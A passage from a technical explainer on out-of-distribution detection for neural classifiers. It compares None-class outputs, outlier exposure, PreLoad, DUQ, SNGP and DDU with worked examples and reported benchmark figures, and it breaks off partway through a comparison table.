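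Outliers also make it possible to learn $\lambda$, because gradient descent on familiar inputs alone would keep raising it. Each outlier contributes a gradient of size $1-p_0$ that lowers $\lambda$. The upward and downward gradients balance when the average $p_0$ over the whole training set equals the share of outliers in it.

The experiments below keep ordinary linear outputs for the known classes and differ in what they teach the network about the outliers.

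### A "None" class with learned weights

The simplest method gives the classifier one more ordinary output. The slot then has its own weight vector and constant, so its logit is $\ell_0=w_0\cdot z+b_0$, and the loss is

$$\operatorname{E}_{\text{familiar}}[-\log p_y]+\gamma\,\operatorname{E}_{\text{outliers}}[-\log p_0]$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the outliers count. Rashid and colleagues trace this "None" class to Zhang and LeCun, who used it in 2017 to improve accuracy with unlabelled images, and to Kristiadi and colleagues, who adapted it to OOD detection in 2022.

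Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what a perfect network would learn from this loss. For an input $x$, the odds of "none" are

$$\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}=\gamma\,\frac{p_{\text{outlier}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

A slot with a fixed constant is ideal only for outliers that are uniform in feature space. Training the slot on outliers replaces this uniform density with that of the training outliers, so $p_0$ is the best possible score if later outliers come from the same distribution.

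Where the densities of familiar inputs and outliers are both zero, the ratio is 0/0. The loss is an average over training inputs, so it doesn't constrain the network's output there. The network has to extrapolate, and a linear layer extrapolates in straight lines.

Suppose a classifier has a single feature $z$ and two classes with logits $2z$ and $-2z$, and training on outliers around $z=8$ has given the None class the logit $3z-5$. None then has the highest logit for every $z$ above 5, including values far beyond any outlier, but never for negative $z$. At $z=-10$, the two classes have logits −20 and 20 and None has −35, so class 2 gets practically all the probability.

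Adding features doesn't remove the problem, because if the None logit grows faster than the logit of class $k$ in one direction, it grows more slowly by the same amount in the opposite direction. ReLU features can't be negative, which rules out some of these opposite directions. If None had the largest weight for every feature, it would therefore have the largest logit once any feature grew large enough. But the loss doesn't require such weights, so whether they arise depends on the training run.

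### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used outliers without adding an output. They trained the network to give every known class the same probability on an outlier, by adding this term to the loss:

$$\gamma\,\operatorname{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_k\log p_k\Big]$$

The loss on an outlier is smallest when each $p_k$ is $1/K$. The detector then uses the top softmax probability, as usual. The outliers for small photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and those for text were sentences from Wikipedia.

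Ten more passes through the training data with this term raised the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10, from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100, and from 0.649 to 0.922 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The test images came from datasets the network had not seen in training. A classifier of house numbers also got better at rejecting emojis, though its only unfamiliar training examples were ordinary photographs.

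Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the ideal output for this loss too. If $q$ is the probability that an input is an outlier, each class gets

$$p_k=(1-q)\,P(k\mid x,\text{familiar})+\frac qK$$

This output can make ambiguous inputs look unfamiliar. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that names the country of a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. One side has a national design, and the other is the same everywhere. With 20 countries, the classifier should give each country a probability of 1/20 when it sees the common side. If the outliers are poker chips, it should give the same probabilities for a chip, so the top probability can't distinguish the coin from the chip. A None class can, since its $p_0$ would be close to 0 for the coin and close to 1 for the chip.

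Real datasets don't seem to contain many such coins. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that a reject class was less competitive than uniform probabilities, but gave no figures. When Bitterwolf and colleagues gave the two methods the same network, training schedule and proportion of outliers, the difference disappeared. Across five combinations of training set and outliers, the average FPR95 was 60.8% for ordinary softmax confidence, 19.5% for outlier exposure and 19.3% for the None class.

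Another of their experiments shows that training on outliers changes the features as well as the output. They gave a network class outputs trained only on familiar images, plus a separate yes-or-no output trained to recognise outliers. The two parts shared every layer below the output. With CIFAR-10 and outliers from OpenImages, a large photograph collection, the top *class* probability alone had an FPR95 of 29.3%, against 53.0% for an ordinary network. Learning to recognise outliers evidently made the shared features more useful for detection. On CIFAR-100 the figure was almost unchanged (67.2% against 67.6%), although with outliers from Tiny Images it fell from 82.3% to 44.9%.

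### PreLoad, an extra logit made of squares

Neither method changes how logits behave far from the data, because the class logits still follow straight lines there. Rashid and colleagues kept the None class but changed its logit. Their method, PreLoad (short for "Producing Larger Logits away from Data"), uses a weighted sum of squared features:

$$\ell_0=\sum_i v_i z_i^2+b_0,\qquad v_i>0$$

Each weight is $e$ raised to a learned number of either sign, so the weight is always positive. The known classes keep their linear logits, and a softmax over all $K+1$ outputs gives the probabilities. The loss is the same as for the plain None class.

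In the example with one feature, setting $v=0.5$ and $b_0=0$ makes the slot's logit $0.5z^2$, which exceeds both class logits whenever $z$ is above 4 or below −4. At $z=10$ and $z=-10$, the slot's logit is 50 and the larger class logit is 20.

The general proof follows the earlier argument about squared distances. Once $\alpha$ is large enough that the scaled input $\alpha x$ is in its last linear piece, each feature $i$ changes linearly with slope $s_i$. The class logits then grow at most in proportion to $\alpha$, while the slot's logit grows like $\alpha^2\sum_i v_is_i^2$. Every $v_i$ is positive, so this sum is positive if any slope is nonzero, and $p_0$ then tends to 1.

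Rashid and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem, that scaling up an input never drives a known class's probability to 1 in any kind of network. The squared terms outgrow the known classes' logits if the features grow without bound, and the gaps between the logits stay bounded if the features do.

PreLoad has no explicit class centres, but completing the square reveals implicit ones:

$$\ell_0-\ell_k=\sum_i v_i(z_i-\mu_{ki})^2-\lambda_k$$

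$$\mu_{ki}=\frac{w_{ki}}{2v_i},\qquad \lambda_k=\sum_i\frac{w_{ki}^2}{4v_i}+b_k-b_0$$

The slot thus scores higher than class $k$ when a weighted squared distance from the centre $\mu_k$ exceeds $\lambda_k$. In the one-feature example, the centres are at 2 and −2, and both constants are 2. A distance-based classifier with a slot is the special case in which every $v_i$ is 1 and all classes share one $\lambda$. PreLoad accepts inputs inside a set of ellipsoids instead of equal spheres, and the outliers help determine the ellipsoids' sizes.

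### Where the guarantee runs out

The guarantee needs only one feature that keeps growing, meaning one with a nonzero slope. Rashid and colleagues instead require the features' slopes to differ from one another. Read literally, that condition often fails for features after a ReLU, because any two inactive units both have a slope of zero.

If every unit in the last layer is inactive, only the constants remain in the logits. Suppose a network takes a single number $x$ and its two features are $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,x-1)$. Both features are zero for every negative $x$. With constants of 3 and 0 for two classes and −2 for the slot, class 1 gets a probability of 0.95 for every negative input, however far it is from zero. The weaker theorem still holds, since 0.95 is less than 1, but it does not rule out confidence this high.

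This is probably rare in large networks. If each of a hundred units were inactive independently with probability one half, all of them would be inactive in about one direction in $10^{30}$. But trained units aren't independent, so this is only a rough indication.

The theorem also doesn't specify how far is far enough. If the smallest $v_i$ is 0.001, a class's weight vector has length 1 and the constants are equal, the proof guarantees that the slot outscores that class only when the feature vector is longer than 1,000. Training can make the weights $v_i$ arbitrarily small.

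It also does not strictly apply to pictures, since pixel values are bounded. It is more relevant to inputs without a fixed range, such as laboratory measurements, where a mistake in the units can multiply a value by a thousand.

### What the squares add and what the outliers add

In their 2024 experiments, Rashid and colleagues trained small LeNet-type networks on images of digits and clothing, and a 16-layer network on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran each method five times. The outliers were 300,000 random images that Hendrycks and colleagues released. The None class and PreLoad scored inputs by $p_0$, while outlier exposure used the top class probability. The paper's formula for the false-positive rate has a misprint in the denominator, but its description in words matches the definition of FPR95 used here.

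The far-away test used random noise images that were either multiplied by 10,000 or shifted by a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. PreLoad's FPR95 was 0% on both kinds of input for all five training sets. Outlier exposure accepted nearly all the inputs in most cases, including 100% of both kinds with the CIFAR networks. The None class had an FPR95 of 20% to 80% for the house-number and two CIFAR training sets.

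Those averages suggest that in each run the None class either wins on all far-away inputs or fails completely. On CIFAR-100 its FPR95 is 20%, with an error bar of 20, which matches the mean and standard error of one complete failure and four perfect runs. For random directions on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 of 40% and error bar of 24.5 fit two failures in five runs, and for house numbers, 80% and 20 fit four. One would expect this pattern if the outcome depends on which weights a run happens to learn.

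The results on real images and bounded noise look very different. Each figure below averages the FPR95 (in percent) over six OOD test sets.

| Training set | Ordinary softmax | Gaussian mixture | Outlier exposure | None class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.9 | 47.7 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Clothing | 70.6 | 35.1 | 31.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| House numbers | 23.7 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
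| CIFAR-10 | 51.1 | 38.0 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 60.2 | 27.5 | 25.9 |

The Gaussian mixture scores an input by the density of familiar training data around its feature vector. It uses no outliers in training, yet it matched PreLoad's perfect score on far-away inputs. On real images it was much worse than the None class, with 66.0% against 27.5% on CIFAR-100.

Outlier data therefore accounts for most of the improvement on realistic inputs, and the quadratic term for the reliability far away. Adding squares to the None class made no clear difference on real images, since the 1.6-point gap on CIFAR-100 is well within error bars of about 5 points. The separate test sets for the CIFAR-100 network make this clearer:

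| OOD images, FPR95 (%) | Ordinary softmax | Outlier exposure | None class | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 71.0 | 60.2 | 21.9 | 19.0 |
| Classrooms | 78.1 | 62.8 | 12.1 | 17.7 |
| Clothing | 65.6 | 56.0 | 7.2 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 79.2 | 80.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 |
| Uniform noise | 96.6 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Smooth noise | 72.7 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 24.2 |

PreLoad has the best average only because of its result on smooth noise. Excluding smooth noise, the None class averages 24.1% and PreLoad 26.2%. On the near-OOD images from CIFAR-10, no method improved on ordinary softmax confidence, and all of them accepted about four images in five.

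Differences in the networks or training settings may explain much of the large gap between outlier exposure and the None class. Rashid and colleagues instead suggest that an output trained on outliers detects them better than the class probabilities do. But in the matched comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the two methods performed about equally on CIFAR-100 as well, at 35.0% and 31.1% with OpenImages and 34.9% and 34.8% with Tiny Images.

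Training with outliers lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 73.6% with the None class and to 71.9% with PreLoad. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no such drop with their None class, so the drop isn't inherent in the method. A second version of PreLoad took an ordinary network that was already trained and trained it for another ten passes with outliers. Its accuracy was 76.8%, but its average FPR95 was 39.5%, and it accepted 88.9% of the near-OOD images.

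A classifier with an extra output can also wrongly flag damaged pictures as unfamiliar, because blurred or noisy photographs may resemble the outliers. When Rashid and colleagues increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, confidence drifted furthest from accuracy in the ordinary network, less with the None class, and least with outlier exposure.

### Real, artificial and unrepresentative outliers

Artificial outliers would save the work of collecting real ones. In ContraMap, random points work well enough as the "uncertain" class, but a map has only two or three dimensions. A small colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, and random values almost never look like a photograph.

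Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. It did so perfectly, but on seven other OOD datasets its AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.71, and below 0.5 on six of them. They also prove that, for ranking inputs, this task is equivalent to estimating the density of familiar images in pixel space. This helps to explain why density models are often poor detectors, since learning to tell photographs from noise teaches a network little about other photographs.

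Outliers closer to the data do not always work better. Hendrycks and colleagues distorted familiar images with noise, and the classifier quickly memorised the distortion without improving on new OOD images. They also tested a generative adversarial network, which learned to produce artificial images near the boundaries between classes. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896. Further training the same classifier on real outliers raised it to 0.972. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding figures were 0.672, 0.693 and 0.779. These results are from 2018, when image generators were far weaker than they are now, so they are limited evidence of what better artificial outliers could do.

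The variety of training outliers seems to matter more than their number. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, 50,000 outliers worked almost as well as a much larger sample. When they used CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average precision-recall score, which reflects both missed outliers and false alarms, was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Using the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped.

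A None class trained on a narrow set of outliers can fail to reject other kinds of unfamiliar input. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one for CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the only outliers. At the usual threshold, the network rejected every house number in the test set but accepted all of the uniform noise. Its FPR95 averaged 54.3% over seven other datasets, against about 66% for an ordinary network. Networks trained with varied photographs as outliers averaged 18.8% with OpenImages and 7.5% with Tiny Images, on slightly different test sets.

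Outliers that have their own labels can be more useful as several classes than as one. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a skin disease classifier by Roy and colleagues that has a separate output for each outlier disease and adds up their probabilities to detect diseases absent from training. This worked much better than putting all the outlier diseases into a single class.

### When outliers and test images share a source

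Tiny Images has an advantage over OpenImages that a deployed system might not enjoy. Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of it. Hendrycks and colleagues and Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their outliers, so no test picture appeared in training, but the outliers and the near-OOD test images still came from the same collection. The effect of changing the source is large:

| Network / near-OOD images | Source of outliers | Ordinary softmax | Outlier exposure | None class |
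|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 62.9% | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 60.4% | 54.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 82.0% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 80.6% | 84.6% | 93.9% |

The table gives the FPR95 from the experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues. When the training outliers came from Tiny Images, a CIFAR-10 network with a None class accepted about a quarter of the near-OOD images. When they came from OpenImages, it accepted 72%, more than an ordinary network trained without outliers, but only 0.05% of new images from OpenImages.

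One explanation is that the slot partly learned to recognise where a picture came from. Pictures from OpenImages had to be shrunk to the size of CIFAR pictures and may differ from them in sharpness or framing. CIFAR-100 shares its origin with CIFAR-10, so a slot that relied on origin would treat its pictures as familiar. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw an extreme form of this when the outliers and the familiar images had been resized by different methods. The network separated the two training sets perfectly but learned nothing that helped on other data.

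This makes PreLoad's near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 less impressive. Its network accepted 27.3% of CIFAR-100 images and the None class accepted 26.5%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary softmax. If the 300,000 random images also came from Tiny Images, as seems likely, part of that improvement may depend on the shared source.

A different score can make the slot less dependent on the outliers used in training. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend scoring inputs by the highest known-class probability of a network with a None class, even though this score mixes ambiguity with unfamiliarity. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers from OpenImages, this lowered the FPR95 on near-OOD inputs from 72.0% to 55.2%, but raised it on house numbers from 2.4% to 7.5%.

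## Which unfamiliar inputs the slot misses

The slot measures distances between features, so no value of $\lambda$ can separate an unfamiliar input from familiar ones if the network gives them nearly the same features. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this failure feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

Much of the evidence on distances to learned centres comes from a classifier called DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification). It gives class $k$ the score $e^{-d_k}$, where $d_k$ is a scaled squared distance to the class centre, and measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest centre. DUQ has no slot and trains a separate yes-or-no output for each class. But rejecting an input when its largest score falls below $e^{-\lambda}$ is the same as rejecting it when the slot has the highest output, so DUQ's results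 indicate how well that rule can work.

### How an unknown class lands on a known centre

Suppose a classifier must distinguish horses from cows, given each animal's horn length and stripe contrast. Horses lie near (0, 0) and cows near (4, 0). A zebra, absent from the training data, lies at (0, 5). If the network uses both numbers as features and $\lambda=4$, the zebra's squared distance to the horse centre is 25 and $p_0$ is above 0.999999. But horn length alone separates horses from cows. If the network keeps only that number, the zebra is exactly at the horse centre and its $p_0$ is 0.018, the same as for a typical horse.

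The training data give the network no reason to keep the stripe feature. Suppose the stripe contrast $s$ has a weight $w$, so that the feature vector is $(h, ws)$, where $h$ is the horn length. Both centres have a second coordinate of 0, so the ordinary softmax loss has no gradient with respect to $w$, and weight decay (the usual penalty on large weights) shrinks $w$ toward zero. A slot makes this slightly worse because its inward pull adds a gradient of $2p_0ws^2$, so any faint shading on a training horse pushes $w$ down further. Once $w$ drops below 0.4, the slot is no longer the highest output for the zebra. But the same pull also tightens the clusters along the directions that the network keeps, which makes displacements there easier to detect.

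Van Amersfoort and colleagues give a similar example in which two numbers describe each input and the label depends only on the sign of the first. Both numbers are usually between −3 and 3. How a classifier should treat the input (1, 1000) depends on what the second number measures. If it is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about it, but if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which treatment is right.

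### Far and near unfamiliar inputs

Far OOD inputs are easier to detect, but even some of these land close to a centre. When van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on CIFAR-10, most familiar photographs had a top score very close to 1. The scores for images of house numbers were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1, which would put about one in ten above 0.9.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) ran a more extensive test in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, training each of several methods 25 times on CIFAR-10 with the same 28-layer network. DUQ had an AUROC of 93.7% for detecting house numbers and 85.9% for the near OOD images of CIFAR-100. The entropy of an ordinary softmax scored 94.4% and 89.4%, so distance to learned centres did slightly worse than softmax on far inputs and clearly worse on near ones.

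Unfamiliar inputs that resemble a known class, such as a new dog breed, are hard to detect. A breed classifier has to respond to ears, coats and muzzles, and a new breed usually combines these in a way similar to some known breed. Its feature vector then lies near that breed's centre because the two dogs are alike in every respect the network learned to measure. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the list of classes. In a classifier with a single class for dogs, a new breed belongs at the dog centre.

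The hardest photographs in these tests come from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, chosen because an ordinary network classified them with confidence. Softmax entropy therefore does no better than guessing on them. Mukhoti and colleagues measured 50.7% for a 50-layer network, where guessing would score 50%. Scoring inputs by the density of training data around the feature vector raised this only to 59.4%. With the density score, a wider network reached 63.2%, but VGG-16, an older design, reached only 51.7%.

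### Corrupted, ambiguous and misread inputs

A blurred photograph of a dog should still be labelled "dog", so $p_0$ would ideally stay low while the classifier labels it correctly and rise when it no longer can. But distance from the centres has no built-in connection to correctness. Corruption raises $p_0$ only if it moves the feature vector away from the centres.

Mukhoti and colleagues measured how well several scores separate clean CIFAR-10 photographs from corrupted versions, and feature density did better than the other single-network methods. In this test, flagging a slightly blurred dog that the classifier still labels correctly counts as a success, but under the definition in OpenOOD v1.5 it would be a false alarm. Someone who wants labels for slightly blurred pictures might therefore prefer a detector that does worse on this test.

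Ambiguous inputs cause the opposite problem, since the slot can reject familiar ones that lie midway between two widely spaced centres. The loss partly counteracts this. Suppose a stroke carries the label 1 half of the time and 7 the other half, and its feature vector lies midway between the two centres, at distance $a$ from each. If the other centres are far away, its average loss is

$$\log\big(2+e^{a^2-\lambda}\big)$$

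With $\lambda=4$, this is 5.01 for centres 6 units apart and 1.10 for centres 4 units apart, and it can't fall below $\log 2\approx0.69$. Training will draw the two centres together until the midpoint counts as familiar, but only if such strokes are common and the centres aren't fixed.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues make a similar argument for DUQ, and in a small test with two overlapping classes the network did learn this arrangement. Mukhoti and colleagues object that DUQ can still score ambiguous inputs as unfamiliar. They tested the consequences with active learning, in which the network's uncertainty determines which examples a person labels next. The pool held 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Labelling an ambiguous digit does little to improve the network, so a good score should select unfamiliar digits rather than ambiguous ones. Training started with 20 labelled digits,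 and five more were added at a time. When the density score selected the digits, the network reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels. With softmax entropy, accuracy never exceeded about 50%, and DUQ also did much worse than the density score.

The software toolkit *probly* (2026) therefore treats DUQ's distance as a measure of total uncertainty and doesn't divide it into ambiguity and unfamiliarity.

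The slot also misses mistakes on familiar classes when the input lands near the wrong centre. If a cat has dog-like features and lands at a squared distance of 0.25 from the dog centre, its $p_0$ is 0.023, as low as that of a real dog in the same place. The slot catches only mistakes that lie far from every centre or between centres. The measured evidence is mixed. For example, the slot in Inhibited Softmax was slightly worse than softmax confidence at finding mistakes on CIFAR-10 but better on film reviews.

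Van Amersfoort and colleagues also mixed familiar and OOD images, rejected the most uncertain ones and measured accuracy on the rest. DUQ beat an ensemble of five networks when the mixture was clothing and digits, and roughly matched it when the mixture was CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers. But the second mixture contained about 26,000 house numbers and only 10,000 photographs, so the result mostly reflects OOD detection and is weak evidence about mistakes on familiar images.

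### The gradient penalty in DUQ

If a network discards too much, one remedy is to require its output to change whenever the input changes. DUQ adds the following penalty to its loss:

$$\beta\Big(\Big\|\nabla_x\sum_k e^{-d_k}\Big\|^2-1\Big)^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how fast the sum of the class scores changes as the pixels change, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the length of the gradient is 1, so it discourages both abrupt changes and no change at all. A one-sided version, which penalised only gradients longer than 1, left DUQ confident in empty regions of a two-dimensional test, because a network whose output doesn't depend on its input incurs no penalty.

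The two-sided penalty made a large difference on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD inputs:

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Seconds per pass through the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 94.1% | 0.906 | 21 |
| DUQ without penalty | 94.2% | 0.861 | 27 |
| DUQ with penalty | 93.2% | 0.927 | 103 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 95.2% | 0.933 | 105 |

Distances to learned centres detected house numbers better than softmax confidence did when the model was trained with the penalty, but worse when it was trained without it. The penalty also lowered accuracy by a percentage point and made training take almost four times as long. At test time, DUQ was still about four times faster than the ensemble. For a model trained on clothing images, with digits as the OOD inputs, the penalty made little difference to detection. The AUROC was 0.948 without it, 0.955 with the best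 weight and 0.934 with the largest.

It isn't clear why the penalty works. The gradient of a single number points in only one direction, and changes to the input at right angles to it can leave the output unchanged. A small colour image has 3,072 numbers, so there are 3,071 independent directions at right angles to the gradient. In the zebra example, a network could satisfy the penalty at most inputs by responding to horn length and ignoring stripes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is speculative and that collapse remains mathematically possible.

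The gradient penalty also made DUQ hard to train on larger problems. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same difficulty on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a 50-layer network, and attributes this to the penalty. DUQ did train after a switch to spectral normalisation and careful tuning, but its AUROC on house numbers was 88.7% with a spread of 6.3 points between runs, compared with 89.6% and a spread of 1.6 points for a density score. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) instead removes the penalty by building the limits on stretching and shrinking into the network itself.

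### Spectral normalisation and feature density

SNGP, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, combines spectral normalisation with an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer's weights can stretch the distance between two inputs. By itself this prevents only excessive stretching. The protection against collapse comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. If a block computes $x+g(x)$, and $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $c$, the triangle inequality gives

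$$(1-c)\|x_1-x_2\|\le\|x_1+g(x_1)-x_2-g(x_2)\|\le(1+c)\|x_1-x_2\|$$

With $c=0.5$, each block can at most halve the distance between two inputs, so ten blocks can shrink it by a factor of at most 1,024. With $c\ge1$ there is no such limit, and two different inputs can end up at the same point.

In practice the limit is often looser than the argument needs. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) set the coefficient to 3 for an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. With an ordinary classifier, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 88.4% with or without spectral normalisation, and the AUROC on house numbers was 94.1% with it and 94.5% without. The paper's own detector showed equally little difference. These results suggest that the residual connections, or something else in the network, account for most of what people have credited to spectral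 normalisation, though a stricter limit might still help.

A lower limit cannot hold everywhere if the network turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features, because any continuous function that does this sends some different inputs to the same point. The limit might still hold on the much smaller set of realistic images, but the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor guide to how much their contents differ. Moving a dog slightly to one side can change more pixel values than replacing it with another breed in the same pose.

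Mukhoti and colleagues kept spectral normalisation but dropped the special output layers. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier and then fits a Gaussian to each class's feature vectors, using their mean and covariance. If an input's total density under these Gaussians is low, DDU treats the input as unfamiliar, and the classifier shouldn't answer. If the density is high, the softmax entropy is used to judge whether the input is ambiguous.

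| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (near) | CIFAR-10 / Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 / Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 81.5 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 78.9 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 83.1 |
| Ensemble of five | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 83.0 |

DDU matched the ensemble using a single network, and its accuracy was about the same as the ordinary classifier's. It beat softmax by 3.5 points on house numbers and about 2 points on near-OOD images. Fitting the Gaussians takes one pass through the training data, but each class needs enough examples to estimate its covariance.

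There is also a theoretical reason to separate the two measurements. Mukhoti and colleagues show that a mixture with one Gaussian per class generally can't give both the best class probabilities and the best density estimate, because the two goals require different Gaussians. A distance-based classifier with a slot uses the same distances for both, so it generally can't do both as well as possible.

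Later tests found smaller benefits. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Zhang, Das and Kumar, 2024) compared the same methods using a different residual network. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the AUROCs were within about a point of one another: 0.928 for softmax, 0.939 for DUQ, 0.940 for SNGP and 0.936 for DDU. But on CIFAR-100, SNGP and DDU reached 0.821 and 0.826, compared with 0.763 for softmax and 0.777 for DUQ. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats a warning from Postels and colleagues that the reliability of such methods is sensitive to the architecture and training choices.

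Zhang, Das and Kumar also argue that limits on stretching can make collapse worse. They are right that if random inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and a function stretches distances by at most a factor $\tau$, its outputs concentrate more tightly around their average as $\tau$ shrinks. But tighter concentration isn't necessarily collapse, since dividing every feature by ten makes $\tau$ ten times smaller and leaves the order of all distances unchanged. Their remedy compares the features with 256 learned reference points before it computes distances to the class centres, and pushes the reference points apart. It scored 0.949 on CIFAR-10 and 0.829 on CIFAR-100, within a point of the best alternative on both.

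### Reading distances at several layers

If two inputs have the same features after one block of a network, they have the same features after every later block. Later blocks can add to this collapse but cannot undo it, so a zebra and a horse may have different features in an earlier layer even if they have the same features in the last one.

Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, use this without retraining the network. They compute a centre for each class at several layers and rescale all feature vectors and centres to length 1. For a new image, they take the highest cosine similarity to any centre at each layer and average these over the layers. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network and five OOD datasets, their method's average AUROC was 95.0%. Softmax confidence scored 90.8%, the Mahalanobis distance 86.6%, and the best competing method, which trains separate detectors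 at different depths, 92.7%.

These comparisons change the type of score as well as the layers, so they don't show how much the additional layers contribute. On ImageNet with a RegNet network, ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the logits, beat the method by 3.5 points. Gul and colleagues average the results for the near OOD pairs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with those for house numbers, which obscures how much the earlier layers help with near inputs.

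Using distances from several layers requires a set of class centres and a weight for each layer. Early layers also respond to lighting and background, so their outputs vary more across familiar images. Training the slot only on the last layer's distances does not optimise the earlier layers' distances for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### When all the training images look alike

Collapse can be especially severe when a classifier's training images all look broadly alike, as with tissue slides from one kind of microscope. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) call such data single-domain in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. The colours and textures common to all the slides don't help to tell one tissue from another, so the network isn't trained to represent them. It may therefore lack the features that would distinguish a satellite photograph from a slide.

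A linear classifier for two classes illustrates how the slot can miss an unfamiliar input. Each input is $x=ya+s$, where $y$ is +1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the class. With weight decay, the best linear features respond only to the direction $a$, since responding to anything else adds to the penalty without lowering the loss. If an unfamiliar input differs from a familiar one only in directions at right angles to $a$, the two inputs have the same features.

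Real networks come close to this. Yang, Kar and colleagues trained a 50-layer network with 2,048 features on eight datasets and estimated how many independent directions the features used. The estimate was about 5 for tissue slides with six training classes, 8 for satellite images with seven and 4.5 for yoga poses with four. For six of the eight datasets, the features used about as many directions as there were classes. They used far more for photographs of rocks and of waste, probably because images of the same class varied so much.

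They then tested detection on images from other domains (far) and on classes that they had left out of training (near). The table gives the FPR95 as OpenOOD v1.5 defines it, the share of familiar images wrongly rejected, averaged over the eight datasets:

| Network and score | Far | Near |
|---|---|---|
| 50-layer network, softmax confidence | 51.3% | 73.0% |
| 50-layer network, energy | 52.7% | 73.9% |
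| 50-layer network, Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| DINOv2 as released, Mahalanobis distance | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| DINOv2 after training on the classes, Mahalanobis distance | 22.3% | 68.3% |

Distance from the class centres halved the false rejections for far inputs, but for near ones it was hardly better than softmax. In its released form, DINOv2, a large image network trained on varied pictures without class labels, detected inputs from other domains almost perfectly but did badly with new classes from the same domain. Further training on the known classes improved near detection somewhat and made far detection about twenty times worse.

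The theory is less convincing than these measurements because its main theorem comes close to assuming collapse. It assumes that familiar and OOD inputs have similar features in the directions that separate the classes and vary little in all other directions. In the six strongly affected datasets, OOD images still varied more than familiar images outside the class directions in 28 of 30 data splits, so a weak signal remains.

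As a remedy, Yang, Kar and colleagues train the network to predict both the class and the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. With the Mahalanobis distance, this lowered false rejections from 25.6% to 13.9% for far inputs and from 70.1% to 59.1% for near ones. Average accuracy did not fall, although accuracy on yoga poses dropped by 4.1 points. The deployed classifier doesn't need DINOv2 and runs as fast as before. But it would still have to reject more than half of all familiar images to catch 95% of the new classes, and Yang, Kar and colleagues describe the near case as largely unsolved.

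### Distance scores and logit scores on the same networks

Which score works best depends on the network. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) tested sixteen existing scores and its own on five trained networks, with eight OOD datasets for each network. The table gives the average AUROC for some of these scores. R18 and WRN are convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, R50 is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and ViT and Swin are transformer-based ImageNet classifiers.

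| AUROC (%) | R18 | WRN | R50 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
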